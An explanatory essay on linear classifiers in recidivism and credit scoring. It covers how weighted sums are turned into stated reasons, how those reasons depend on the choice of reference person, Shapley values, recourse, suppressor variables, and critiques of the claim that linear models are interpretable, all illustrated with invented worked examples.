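# Linear classifiers and the demand for explainable predictions about people

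## Scores that predict behaviour, and the case for keeping them linear

A statistical score for predicting behaviour turns recorded facts about a person into a number that someone uses to make a decision. Lenders use such scores to predict missed repayments. Courts and parole boards use them to predict recidivism, meaning a new arrest, conviction or imprisonment within a set period, often two or three years after release. The methods range from short sums that a clerk can do by hand to computer models with millions of internal settings. Many researchers and some officials think that decisions about people should rest on simple methods, usually linear classifiers, which add up weighted facts about a person and compare the total with a threshold. They argue that people can see why a linear classifier gave a particular result, and that it predicts nearly as well as more complicated models.

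In 2013 a Wisconsin court convicted Eric Loomis of fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. According to Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017), the court refused him probation and sentenced him to six years in prison, partly because a computer program had rated him "high risk". Northpointe, the private company that developed the program, kept its workings secret.

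Several people might ask why Loomis got that rating. Loomis would want to know which facts counted against him and whether the records were right. The judge would need to know what the rating already covers, to avoid counting a criminal record twice. A regulator would care more about how the rule treats everyone than about Loomis's case. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, says lawyers and clerks must also be able to understand how a risk tool reaches its prediction.

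### How a linear score works

A feature is one recorded fact about a person that a model uses, such as age or number of prior arrests. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In a made-up example, a parole board's rule adds 0.4 for each prior arrest, subtracts 0.1 for each year of age, and adds 1 if the person has broken parole conditions before. It predicts a new arrest when the total is above −0.5. A thirty-year-old with four prior arrests who once broke parole scores 1.6 − 3.0 + 1.0 = −0.4, so the rule predicts a new arrest. A thirty-two-year-old with the same record scores −0.6, so it does not.

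Textbooks write the rule as "predict yes if w·x + b is above 0". Here x is the list of the person's features, w is the list of weights, and w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight. The constant b sets the threshold; in the example b is 0.5. Usually a computer finds the weights that best fit past cases with known outcomes.

With two features, each person is a point on a sheet of paper, and the rule is a straight line separating those who get a yes from those who get a no. With three features, the line becomes a flat plane. The boundary stays flat however many features there are.

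Logistic regression, one of the most common methods for scoring people, computes the same kind of total, s, and converts it to a probability with an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The curve always rises, so a cut-off on the probability is equivalent to a cut-off on s. Flagging everyone above 50 percent means flagging everyone with s above 0, and an 80 percent cut-off corresponds to s of about 1.39. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) states the general version of this equivalence. Logistic regression therefore counts as a linear classifier once someone fixes a cut-off.

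In a nonlinear model, a feature's effect on the prediction can vary with its own value or with other features. Five prior arrests might raise the prediction a lot for a 20-year-old man but hardly at all for a 60-year-old. Neural networks can learn such patterns, as can random forests, which average the answers of many branching sets of yes/no questions.

Researchers often compare models by their AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Social Determinants of Recidivism* (Shirvaikar and Lakshminarayan, 2020) reports that logistic regression on records from four American states had an AUC between 0.68 and 0.72 in Florida, North Carolina and Michigan, and 0.92 in California.

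### Linear in which features

Whether a model counts as linear depends on which features are chosen as its inputs, as Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) make explicit in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*.

If a linear model takes age as a single number, each extra year must change the score by the same amount, whether a person goes from 19 to 20 or from 60 to 61. Criminologists would not expect risk to change so evenly. The modeller can instead replace age with yes/no features ("under 21", "21 to 29", "30 to 44" and so on), each with its own weight. The score can then fall in steps, or fall and rise again, while the model remains a weighted sum.

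Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, give a real example of a point scale, a linear model with small whole-number weights that a person can add up by hand. It predicts whether a bank's client will open an account after a marketing call, and one of its inputs is an interest rate. The client's score loses 2 points when the rate reaches 200 on the scale of the data, gains 5 at 400 and gains another 2 at 500, so the rate's net effect falls before it rises (0, −2, +3, +5).

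Besides cutting one quantity into bands, derived features can capture interactions that a linear rule on raw facts misses, such as "under 21 and more than three arrests". *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) gives an example of a classifier that is nonlinear in the original features but linear in a set of more abstract ones that people can still understand. Recording a neural network's output as a feature and giving it a weight of 1 also produces a linear classifier, but this would not explain its predictions. A demand for linearity therefore constrains very little unless it also limits which features can be used.

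Interpretability also depends on the number of features, which banding increases. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) treats a linear classifier as a readable rule only if few of its weights are nonzero. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) classes one standard form of logistic regression as not interpretable because it may keep many features. A variant that drops features gave short models on data from Broward County, Florida, but on data from Kentucky it still kept too many features for the model to be easy to read.

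### The argument in five steps

Different writers defend different parts of the case for linear classifiers. Put together, it runs like this:

1. When a score helps to decide something important about a person, somebody has a claim to an explanation.
2. The weights of a linear classifier provide that explanation.
3. The people who receive the explanation can understand it and use it.
4. Choosing a linear classifier over a nonlinear model costs little accuracy.
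5. It costs little because data with many features are nearly linearly separable, which means that a flat boundary divides the people who had the outcome from those who did not with few errors.

The law partly supports the demand for explanations. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, point to the American credit statute that requires lenders to tell rejected applicants "the principal reason for the denial". But Babic and Cohen (2024), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, challenge what they see as a growing consensus that machine-learning systems must be explainable. They argue that explainability must meet certain conditions before it can be a moral requirement, let alone a legal one, and that current methods often fail to meet them.

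The assumption most often taken for granted is that a linear classifier's weights explain its predictions. *Statistical Verification of Linear Classifiers* (2025), which concerns medical tests based on gene activity, calls linear classifiers interpretable simply because each feature has a weight. *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier* (2019) measures an explanation by the size of the region of cases it covers, and proves that the linear classifier with two labels is the most explainable classifier by that measure. The result depends on the measure, though, and an explanation can cover a large region without giving Loomis a reason he could check. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) cites claims from the literature that linear models are "easy to interpret" but objects that simplicity alone does not make them so, for instance when features are correlated.

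People may not be able to use the explanation a linear model provides. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) reports a study with 36 participants in which logistic models gave limited and misleading explanations. Ustun and colleagues point out that even someone who understands a linear rule perfectly may have no way to change the result if the rule depends on age or past events.

The accuracy claim has the most evidence behind it, at least for tabular data. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, and that more complex classifiers often do no better on structured data with meaningful features. Her claim covers any model whose workings a person can follow, including short decision trees, which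 are not linear, so it supports simple models in general rather than linear ones in particular. For recidivism, *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) reported the most quoted result, that a simple linear predictor was as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that collects 137 features.

Shirvaikar and Lakshminarayan picked logistic regression for their study because it was easy to explain and about as accurate as three other methods. In Florida all four were right between 67.0 and 67.5 percent of the time. They also report a clearly higher AUC for logistic regression than for random forests, 0.72 against 0.66 in Florida, but this lead looks doubtful. In every state the forest's AUC is within about a point and a half of its accuracy, as one would expect if AUC were computed from yes/no answers instead of graded scores, which would understate it. In *Addressing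 Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, Keswani and Celis (2022) admit that restricting part of their analysis to linear classifiers may seem limiting, but defend the choice by noting that these classifiers come close to the best known results on the standard fairness datasets they use.

Separability appears as an explicit premise less often. Moshkovitz and colleagues state it most plainly, writing that "real datasets are close to being separable and even linearly separable", and base a method for learning point scales on this premise. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018) uses the mathematics of random points in many dimensions to conclude that simple linear rules classify high-dimensional data well, but warns that real data are far from the idealised case. *Linear classifier, least-squares cost function, and outliers* (2018) makes the more modest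 claim that linear classifiers become competitive when there are very many inputs, as in sorting documents by topic. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, the statistician David Hand held that few real datasets have exactly linear boundaries, but that a flat surface can still do "surprisingly well" because the two groups tend to have different centres.

The accuracy claim does not depend on separability. Flat and curved boundaries may predict equally well because people with the same record go on to do different things, so no model can be right about all of them. The Florida figures fit that explanation better, since all four methods were about equally accurate and each was wrong about a third of the time. Lin and colleagues offer another explanation, that a flexible model can learn thresholds and interactions that hold in one place or period and fail in the next. In a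 simplified setting, they prove that the linear model predicts better in the new place if the nonlinear pattern carries over at less than half its strength. They also note that the flexible model should do better where the nonlinear pattern is stable, and that a linear relationship can break down in a new place too.

### What "requirement" means

When writers say that a field requires linear models, they may mean a legal rule, a professional norm or an assumption that makes research easier, and these carry very different weight.

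American lenders have an enforceable duty to give rejected borrowers a reason, but they can choose which model to use. Otto and colleagues write that highly regulated fields such as banking often restrict nonlinear predictors, citing the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the European Union's data protection regulation and the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk. But they describe the emphasis of these texts on explainability and documentation as one that "favors" models such as linear regression. A bank that picks a linear model because its supervisor will approve it faster is making a prudent choice rather than obeying a ban on the alternatives.

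Partnership on AI's *Requirement 4*, from its recommendations on risk assessment in criminal justice, is that predictions and the way a tool makes them must be easily interpretable. Partnership on AI is not a regulator, so the requirement binds as other professional norms do, through reputation and through the contracts and policies that adopt it. The text is mostly about what the tool shows judges, clerks, lawyers and defendants, and a short list of if-then rules could satisfy it as well as a weighted sum.

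The research assumption that classifiers are linear is the easiest to mistake for a stronger claim, because so many papers make it. Strategic classification, the study of people who change their features to get a better result from a classifier, is an example. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) observes that after more than a decade the field still works mostly with linear classifiers, although lenders, employers and universities regularly use nonlinear ones. The field does so because linear classifiers are easier to analyse. If the cost of changing one's features is the straight-line distance moved, everyone who games a linear rule moves in the same direction, which only shifts the flat boundary by a fixed amount. With a curved boundary, people move in different directions, and parts of the boundary can disappear.

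Some papers assume the data are linear too. In *The Strategic Perceptron*, Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2020) assume the unmanipulated data are linearly separable in order "to isolate the effect of manipulation". In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) define a candidate as truly qualified when a weighted sum of their features passes a threshold, with separate weights for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. This definition guarantees a perfect linear rule for each group's unaltered features, which lets them prove clean results about which group the errors fall on. These are reasonable ways to study manipulation, but they are not evidence that the records of real parolees or borrowers are linearly separable, and neither is the number of papers that make the same assumption.

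## How a weighted sum is turned into reasons

A linear classifier's weights are the same for everyone, so a list of them does not explain one person's result. The made-up parole rule, with weights of 0.4 per prior arrest, −0.1 per year of age and 1 for a past breach, gave the thirty-year-old a total of −0.4, just over the threshold of −0.5. His age lowered his total by 3 points, which is in his favour. But every prisoner's age lowers the total, so whether his counts for or against him depends on whom he is compared with. Most prisoners who come before the board may be older than thirty, and compared with them, his age counts against him.

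### Contributions and the reference person

The usual method picks a reference person, who can be real or an average, and computes a contribution for each feature:

contribution of feature j = w_j(x_j − r_j)

Here w_j is the weight, x_j is the person's value and r_j is the reference person's value. Suppose the prisoners before the board have an average age of 35 and an average of two prior arrests, and 30 percent of them have broken parole, which enters the sum as 0.3. The average prisoner then scores 0.8 − 3.5 + 0.3 = −2.4, which is 2 points below the thirty-year-old. The thirty-year-old's two extra arrests contribute 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, being five years younger contributes −0.1 × (−5) = 0.5, and his breach contributes 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, which add up to the 2-point difference.

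The contributions always add up to the difference between the person's total and the reference total. The person's total is the sum of w_j x_j plus the constant b, and the reference total is the sum of w_j r_j plus the same b. Subtracting the reference total from the person's total cancels b and leaves the sum of the contributions, w_j(x_j − r_j).

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) applies this formula to declined loan applications. It uses the total s rather than the probability that logistic regression computes from s. This is a good choice because contributions measured in points add up whatever the starting level, unlike contributions measured in percentage points. Adding 1 to s raises the probability from 50 to 73 percent if s starts at 0, but only from 88 to 95 percent if s starts at 2.

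To turn contributions into reasons, someone sorts them by size, drops the ones that helped the person, and puts the largest few into words. American lenders do this for the letters they must send to rejected applicants, and a sample letter from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, introduces them as "the reasons you did not score well compared with other applicants". The thirty-year-old's list would begin with his arrests, then his breach of parole, then his age. The list would leave out the sizes of the contributions, so he would not learn that the first two were almost equal.

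### Why the reference can reorder the reasons

The average prisoner is only one possible reference. The table compares the same man, under the same rule, with two others. One is the person with the best possible score, who is 70 (the oldest age in these invented records) and has no arrests or breaches. The other is the average of the people who narrowly avoided being flagged.

| | Average prisoner | Best possible score | Just below the threshold |
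|---|---|---|---|
| Reference values | 35 years, 2 arrests, 0.3 breaches | 70 years, no arrests, no breach | 28 years, 3.5 arrests, 0.7 breaches |
| Reference score | −2.4 | −7.0 | −0.7 |
| Prior arrests | +0.8 | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| Age | +0.5 | +4.0 | −0.2 |
| Breach of parole | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Difference to explain | 2.0 | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| First reason | Arrests | Age | Breach of parole |

Each reference produces a different first reason, and all three lists are arithmetically correct. When the reference is the best possible score, features with a wide range tend to rank first, because each feature is compared with the end of its range. The thirty-year-old's age even counts in his favour when he is compared with people just below the threshold, because they are slightly younger.

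Lenders use all of these references. According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly set the reference at or near the maximum of each feature, but they think a median would be more reasonable. VantageScore's *You may receive negative reason codes, even with a high credit score* (2018) explains that a consumer who scores 825 out of a possible 850 still receives a list of negative reasons because the list accounts for the missing 25 points. The Federal Reserve's official commentary on the American credit rules accepts a comparison with all applicants or with those at or just above the passing score. In the table, those two methods give different first reasons.

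Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often such a disagreement occurs in simulated credit records. They trained boosted trees, a nonlinear model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and set a cut-off that declined the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. They then explained each refusal by comparing the applicant with 50 others who had only just passed. For 32 percent of the declined applicants, the leading reason depended on whether they drew those 50 at random or chose the ones most similar to the applicant. The model's errors had a much smaller effect. When they kept the comparison group fixed and replaced the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation, the leading reason changed for only about 7 percent.

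One of their applicants had a recent, serious late payment and was using 53 percent of the available credit limit. The randomly drawn group was also using 53 percent on average, so credit use contributed nothing to the gap, and late payments ranked first with a contribution of 1.87. The total gap was only 1.76 because other features partly offset this. The 50 most similar applicants all had late payments too but were using only 27 percent of their limits, so compared with them, credit use ranked first with 1.14. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. Their model was nonlinear, but the invented table shows that a plain weighted sum has the same problem.

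No reference is neutral, because the right one depends on the question. Comparing someone with the average explains why they rate worse than most people, while comparing them with those who narrowly got through explains why they narrowly missed out. If a list of reasons leaves out the reference, the reader can't tell which question it answers.

### The distance to the other decision

An affected person may care less about how the score arose than about what would have changed the decision. For a linear classifier this takes one division. Changing feature j by an amount d changes the total by w_j d. To land exactly on the threshold, the change must cancel w·x + b, so

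d = −(w·x + b) / w_j

For the thirty-year-old, w·x + b is −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1. If he were one year older (0.1 / 0.1), the total would fall to 0 and he would not be flagged, since the rule flags only totals above the threshold. A quarter of an arrest fewer would have the same effect, which in practice means one fewer arrest. Age had the smallest contribution when the reference was the average prisoner, but it is the only feature that will change his result without anyone doing anything.

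If all the features may change at once, the shortest route to the boundary has length

|w·x + b| / ||w||

where ||w|| is the length of the list of weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. The formula follows from the fact that a step of a given length changes the total most when it points in the direction of w, and then changes it by ||w|| per unit of length. Dividing the gap by ||w|| therefore gives the shortest step. In the parole example ||w|| is the square root of 0.16 + 0.01 + 1, about 1.08, and the distance is about 0.09.

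This second formula is of limited use because its shortest step would give the man 0.034 fewer arrests and 0.085 fewer breaches and make him three days older, which is impossible. The step also depends on the units. If the records gave age in decades instead of years, the weight on age would be −1 instead of −0.1 and the rule would flag the same people, but the shortest step would make him five and a half months older. The one-feature formula does not depend on the units, because one year and a tenth of a decade are the same change.

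Both formulas work because a feature has the same effect on everyone's score. For example, one more arrest adds 0.4 at any age. A single short table of weights therefore covers the whole population. The effect on the decision still differs from person to person, since one fewer arrest would clear only those whose scores are within 0.4 of the threshold.

In a nonlinear model, raising a feature can help an applicant at some values and hurt at others. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, found examples in a boosted-tree model trained on consumer credit records. One applicant, who was using 99 percent of the available credit, would have got a loan by cutting this to 66 percent but not by cutting it to 55 percent. Another earned 4,100 a month and, if only income changed, would have had to earn at least 581 less to be approved. Advice to use less credit would have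 been unreliable for the first applicant, and advice to earn more would have been wrong for the second. Cheon and colleagues note that a linear classifier such as logistic regression rules out such reversals, which is an advantage for anyone who has to act on an explanation.

### When the credit no longer divides

In another invented example, a point scale gives 2 points for being under 25 and 3 points for five or more arrests, and flags anyone who scores above 4. The reference person has neither feature and scores 0. A 22-year-old with six arrests scores 5, with 2 points from age and 3 from arrests. Because the score is linear, each feature contributes the same number of points whichever is added first, and removing either one lowers the score by exactly that feature's points.

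Now suppose the scale gives 5 points when both features hold and nothing otherwise. The 22-year-old still scores 5, but how much of that is due to age depends on how it is measured. If age is added first, it contributes 0, because age alone earns nothing. If it is added after the arrests, it contributes all 5. Removing either feature from the finished score takes away all 5 points, so crediting each feature with the points lost when it is removed gives shares that add up to 10. Sudjianto and Burakov prove a version of this for two yes/no features that predict default only in combination. Crediting each feature with what it adds to the other yields twice the true total.

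The standard way out is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. It averages a feature's effect over every order in which one could add the features. For a model with K features the formula is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score of someone with the person's values for the features in S and the reference values for the rest. With two features there are two orders, so age gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 5 = 2.5, and arrests get 2.5 as well. Nair and colleagues reach the same split without game theory by calculating a feature's effect twice, once with the other feature at the applicant's value and once with it at the reference value, and taking the average.

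Shapley showed that only this division meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who changes nothing gets nothing, and a member's share in two games combined is the sum of their shares in each. For a linear model with the same reference, feature j's share is again w_j(x_j − r_j), because its contribution is the same whatever order the features are added in.

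The conditions make 2.5 a fair share, but the score would not necessarily change by that amount without the feature. If the 22-year-old turned 25, the score would fall by 5. In a linear model, a feature's fair share is also the amount the score would change without it, which is mainly why linear models are easier to turn into reasons than other models.

Still, the two scales flag the same people, those under 25 with five or more arrests. Under the additive scale, a letter to the 22-year-old would rank arrests (3 points) above age (2 points), although changing either fact alone would have removed the flag. A linear score can be divided into points in only one way, but those points don't necessarily measure how much each fact mattered to the yes-or-no decision.

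Shapley values also require new choices. Six features require 64 versions of the score, one for each set, and thirty would require more than a billion, so software has to approximate. SHAP, the most popular software method, fills in the "absent" features with values from a background dataset. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing this dataset changes the quantity SHAP estimates, so the choice of reference still matters but is harder to see. Averaging scores also gives a different result from averaging probabilities. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, a total s is equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average of s is 2, but the average probability corresponds to an s of only 1.05.

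The way a feature is represented can change the reasons given for a prediction. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a lending model that rejects Ann, who is 30. If the explanation treats her age as "under 50" instead of 30, the importance of age falls, though the model stays the same. A company worried about an age discrimination complaint could pick the version that makes age look unimportant.

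### A clear rule with no way out

Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that the person can change, such as income but not age. The one-feature formula does not include this restriction, so it can give an answer such as a quarter of an arrest fewer.

Their method searches only through permitted changes. For each feature that a person can alter, the user lists the possible values. For example, the number of credit cards must be a whole number, and a doctorate can be gained but not lost. A yes/no variable marks whether each value is chosen, and at most one new value per feature may be chosen. The search then looks for the easiest combination whose weighted changes add up to enough to reach the threshold. This is an integer program, a type of optimisation problem that good software can solve. Because the classifier is linear,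 the condition for changing the decision is a simple sum, and in Ustun and colleagues' experiments the software took less than a tenth of a second per person. It either returned the easiest change or proved that no permitted change would reverse the decision.

Because features have different units, they measure the size of a change in percentiles of the population. A size of 0.25 means that the person has to move at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. They repeat the search, each time ruling out the combinations of features already found, to produce a "flipset", a list of alternative ways to get the other decision. One applicant in their data could get credit by raising the most recent card payment from $0 to $790, or by paying $515 and having two months with a zero balance instead of one.

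They tried this on three sets of credit records:

- With 30,000 credit card customers and 16 features, they trained logistic models under increasingly strong pressure to use few features. The error rate hardly moved. The models with the weakest pressure gave everyone recourse, but as the pressure rose some people lost it, and for the rest the median cost went from 0.20 to 0.39. The main obstacle was a feature recording whether the person had ever defaulted, and Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one for recent defaults.
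- With 150,000 borrowers and 10 features, they trained one model on a sample of everyone and another on the same sample without people under 35. Both approved 10 percent of applicants. For young adults the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.
- With 1,000 loan customers and 26 features, they left sex out of the model. The cost of recourse could still differ between men and women who had the same outcome and a similar predicted risk.

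The first result is in tension with the advice to keep linear models short so that people can read them. Ustun and colleagues warn against inferring a general link between short models and lost recourse, and one dataset could not establish it. But a shorter model could remove recourse by keeping features that a person cannot change and dropping ones that they can.

They also prove when a linear classifier guarantees recourse. If people can change every feature, and the model does not give everyone the same answer, then everyone can get the better decision by changing their features. One changeable feature is enough if it has no upper limit, although the required change may be unrealistic, such as earning a million dollars. When features have limits and at least one is fixed, some people may be unable to get the better decision.

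Cheon and colleagues give a small example in which maximizing accuracy produces this result. The two features are being 60 or older and having at least $60,000 in savings. Among younger applicants with such savings, 30 of 40 repaid. Among older applicants, 10 of 40 with such savings repaid, as did 10 of 30 without them. The most accurate rule therefore approves only younger people with savings. As a point scale, it adds 1 point for savings, subtracts 1 for being 60 or older and approves anyone who reaches 1. The rule is very clear, but a 65-year-old applicant can't pass no matter how much they save.

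Cheon and colleagues used home-equity loan records from 5,842 people to train a logistic regression, then examined everyone it would deny. Of those people, 41.0 percent could get approval by changing one feature, 36.8 percent would have to change two or more, and 22.2 percent had no way to get it. They regard these as best-case figures because they ruled out only changes that nobody could make and did not consider how hard the others would be.

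They also checked lists of the four most important features according to SHAP, which is how many lenders choose their stated reasons. For the same logistic regression, 77.3 percent of the lists contained no feature that could have changed the decision by itself. Most of this was unavoidable, because for 59 percent of the denied applicants no change to a single feature would have reversed the decision. But the lists named a useful feature for only 22.7 percent of people, when it was possible for 41.0 percent. Leaving out features that nobody can change raised the 22.7 percent only to 29.7 percent. Even in a linear model, the features that contribute most to a score are not necessarily the ones a person could change to get a different decision.

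Linearity also did not reliably give more people recourse. On the home-equity data, 22.2 percent of those whom logistic regression denied had no recourse, compared with 31.3 percent for a random forest and 53.1 percent for boosted trees. On a larger set of consumer loans, logistic regression had the highest share, at 15.6 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for the random forest and 11.5 percent for boosted trees. Which features the model uses, and who can change them, seems to matter at least as much as the model's form. Linearity does make recourse easier to check. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) extends the search from individuals to groups defined by their features, so that a developer can find groups with no recourse before anyone uses the model.

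Telling people how to change a decision can backfire. Ustun and colleagues point out that a borrower might follow the advice, get the loan and then default, because the change improved the score but not the ability to repay. A flipset may also mislead someone who makes the recommended change if a feature not on the list changes in a way that lowers the score.

This idea fits recidivism scores less well, because almost all their inputs are either age or past events. The thirty-year-old cannot undo an arrest or a breach of parole. If he were 22 with the same record, he would score 0.4 and not reach the threshold until he was 31. Ustun and colleagues suggest the weaker standard that defendants should at least be able to escape a prediction of reoffending by "clearing their criminal history", since otherwise the rule would flag some of them for their age alone. The made-up parole rule meets that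 standard, because an eighteen-year-old with a clean record scores −1.8, well below the threshold. But a court or legislature, not the defendant, decides whether to clear a record.

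## Where the weights give misleading reasons

The weights of a linear classifier show exactly how the score would change if a feature changed. But even when the model is accurate, a feature with a large positive weight may not be associated with reoffending or default, the feature with the largest weight may not be the most important, and changing a feature may change the score without changing the outcome. Readers usually assume otherwise on all three points.

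### Features that cancel out noise

In an invented example, a person's recorded arrests equal the offences they committed plus the extra arrests that result from living in a heavily patrolled area. A second feature, patrols, records those extra arrests. Patrols are unrelated to how much people offend, and later offending depends only on past offences. The best linear rule is arrests minus patrols, with weights of 1 and −1, because the subtraction gives the exact number of offences. Patrols get a weight of the same size as arrests, although patrols alone would not help predict who will reoffend. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

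Suppose the average person has committed two offences and has two extra arrests from patrols, for a total of four recorded arrests and a score of 2. A woman with three arrests in an area with no patrols scores 3. Compared with the average person, her arrests contribute −1 and the lack of patrols contributes +2, so the only reason against her is that she lives in an unpatrolled area. Her score and the contributions are correct, but she would probably conclude that people from such areas reoffend more, which is false here. The useful explanation is that three arrests in an unpatrolled area point to more offending than three arrests in a patrolled one, and that can't be shown in a list of separate reasons.

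The example assumes that the model predicts offending itself. If the outcome is a new arrest, as in many recidivism studies, heavy patrols make that outcome more likely too, and the weight on patrols would be closer to zero or even positive.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described the problem for brain research in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Scientists were reading classifier weights as maps of the brain areas involved in a task, and the paper's authors warn that a surgeon who trusted such a map could cut in the wrong place. In one of their examples, two groups differ on the first of two measurements and have the same average on the second, but the noise in the two measurements is correlated. The first measurement alone has a correlation of 0.83 with group membership, and the second has 0.04. The best combination reaches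 0.92, and it gives the uninformative second measurement twice the weight of the first.

Post-hoc explanation methods don't remove the problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that give suppressors nonzero importance, including SHAP and methods that look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. The paper also warns about this problem in discrimination audits. An auditor who finds a weight on sex or race in a hiring model can't tell from the weight alone whether the model treats that feature as evidence about job performance or uses it to remove a distortion from another feature.

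*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a medical model that subtracts a baseline, which differs between men and women, from a disease marker. It concludes that such examples "refute" the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. That seems too strong. A woman scored for reoffending by a linear model can still recompute her score and check whether the police recorded her arrests correctly, though she can't use the weights to learn who reoffends.

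### How weights depend on the other features and on the units

When features are correlated, their individual weights can give misleading reasons even if every feature is informative. Suppose every prisoner has exactly half as many convictions as arrests. A weight of 0.4 on arrests and none on convictions then gives the same scores as 0.2 on arrests and 0.4 on convictions, or 0.6 on arrests and −0.4 on convictions. Under the last rule, convictions count in a prisoner's favour. In real records the relation is only approximate, so the rules would differ slightly in accuracy, but the differences may be too small to show which rule is best. The combined contribution of arrests and convictions is the same under all three rules, so a single reason such as "criminal record" is more reliable than two separate ones.

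A weight can also change sign when the modeller adds or removes another feature. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist, gives the example of flu vaccination, whose association with flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. In a made-up population of 100 old and 100 young people, 80 of the old are vaccinated, and the risk of flu among the old is 10 percent with the vaccine and 20 percent without. Twenty of the young are vaccinated, and their risks are 1 and 2 percent. The vaccine halves the risk in both groups, but 8.2 percent of all vaccinated people get flu, compared with 5.6 percent of the unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. Vaccination would therefore get a positive weight in a model without age and a negative weight in a model that includes it.

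The size of a weight also depends on units. In the made-up parole rule, the weight on age was −0.1 in years and −1 in decades. With age in years, a past breach has the largest weight, at 1, followed by arrests at 0.4 and then age. But people differ far more in years of age than in breaches. If the standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) is 10 years for age, 2 for arrests and 0.46 for breaches, a typical difference between people moves the score by 1.0 through age, 0.8 through arrests and 0.46 through breaches, which reverses the order.

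Multiplying each weight by the feature's spread removes the units but makes the ranking depend on the population. In a prison for young offenders where ages vary by only 2 years, the same rule would give age an effect of 0.2. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2019) instead measure a model's reliance on a feature by shuffling that feature's values among people and recording how much worse the predictions get. They prove that, for linear models, changing a feature's units doesn't change this measure. They also show that models with the same weight on a feature can rely on it to different degrees, because reliance reflects correlations with other features and the weight doesn't.

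### Lipton's case against the comparison with deep networks

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, disputes the popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of calculation. He argues that the claim has no clear meaning until someone defines interpretability, and that under some definitions it is false.

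One definition of interpretability is that a person can work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. A linear model with 5,000 features fails this test, while a small neural network with six inputs and three intermediate units has only 25 numbers to follow. Another definition requires every input and weight to have an intuitive meaning. Linear models often need heavily processed features to match the accuracy of a deep network, which can work on raw or lightly processed records. A credit applicant can understand "two late payments" but would learn little from a weight on the logarithm of late payments per open account, adjusted for the age of the file. Lipton cites his own work on medical records, where linear models came close to a neural network only with heavily processed features.

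He accepts that linear models are more interpretable if that means understanding the training method, since one can prove that training reaches a unique solution. The solution isn't always unique, however, for example when features duplicate one another or when the data are separable and many boundaries fit equally well.

Lipton's argument applies mostly to models with many or heavily processed features. If a linear model and a deep network use the same eight plain facts about a defendant, the linear model is easier to follow by any of his definitions. He also warns that post-hoc explanations, which deep networks usually need, can be plausible but misleading.

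*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) tries to supply the missing definition of interpretability. It treats one class of models as more interpretable than another if questions about its predictions take less computation to answer. By this definition, and under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, linear models are strictly more interpretable than neural networks. This fits with how quickly Ustun and colleagues could find recourse for linear classifiers. But the definition concerns what a computer can work out from a model, so a reader can still mistake a suppressor for evidence.

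### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Usually many different models predict about equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Dong and Rudin studied this by predicting recidivism within two years for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, from six yes/no features for age, race, gender, prior record, juvenile record and current charge. Among the logistic models that were nearly as accurate as the best one, some relied on race and others did not. Models that relied less on prior record tended to rely more on race.

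Suppose that people who have committed a crime are more likely to reoffend whatever their race, but that courts are more likely to convict Black people. Race and prior record would then carry overlapping information, and a model could use either. So finding one accurate model that uses race would not show that race is needed to predict reoffending.

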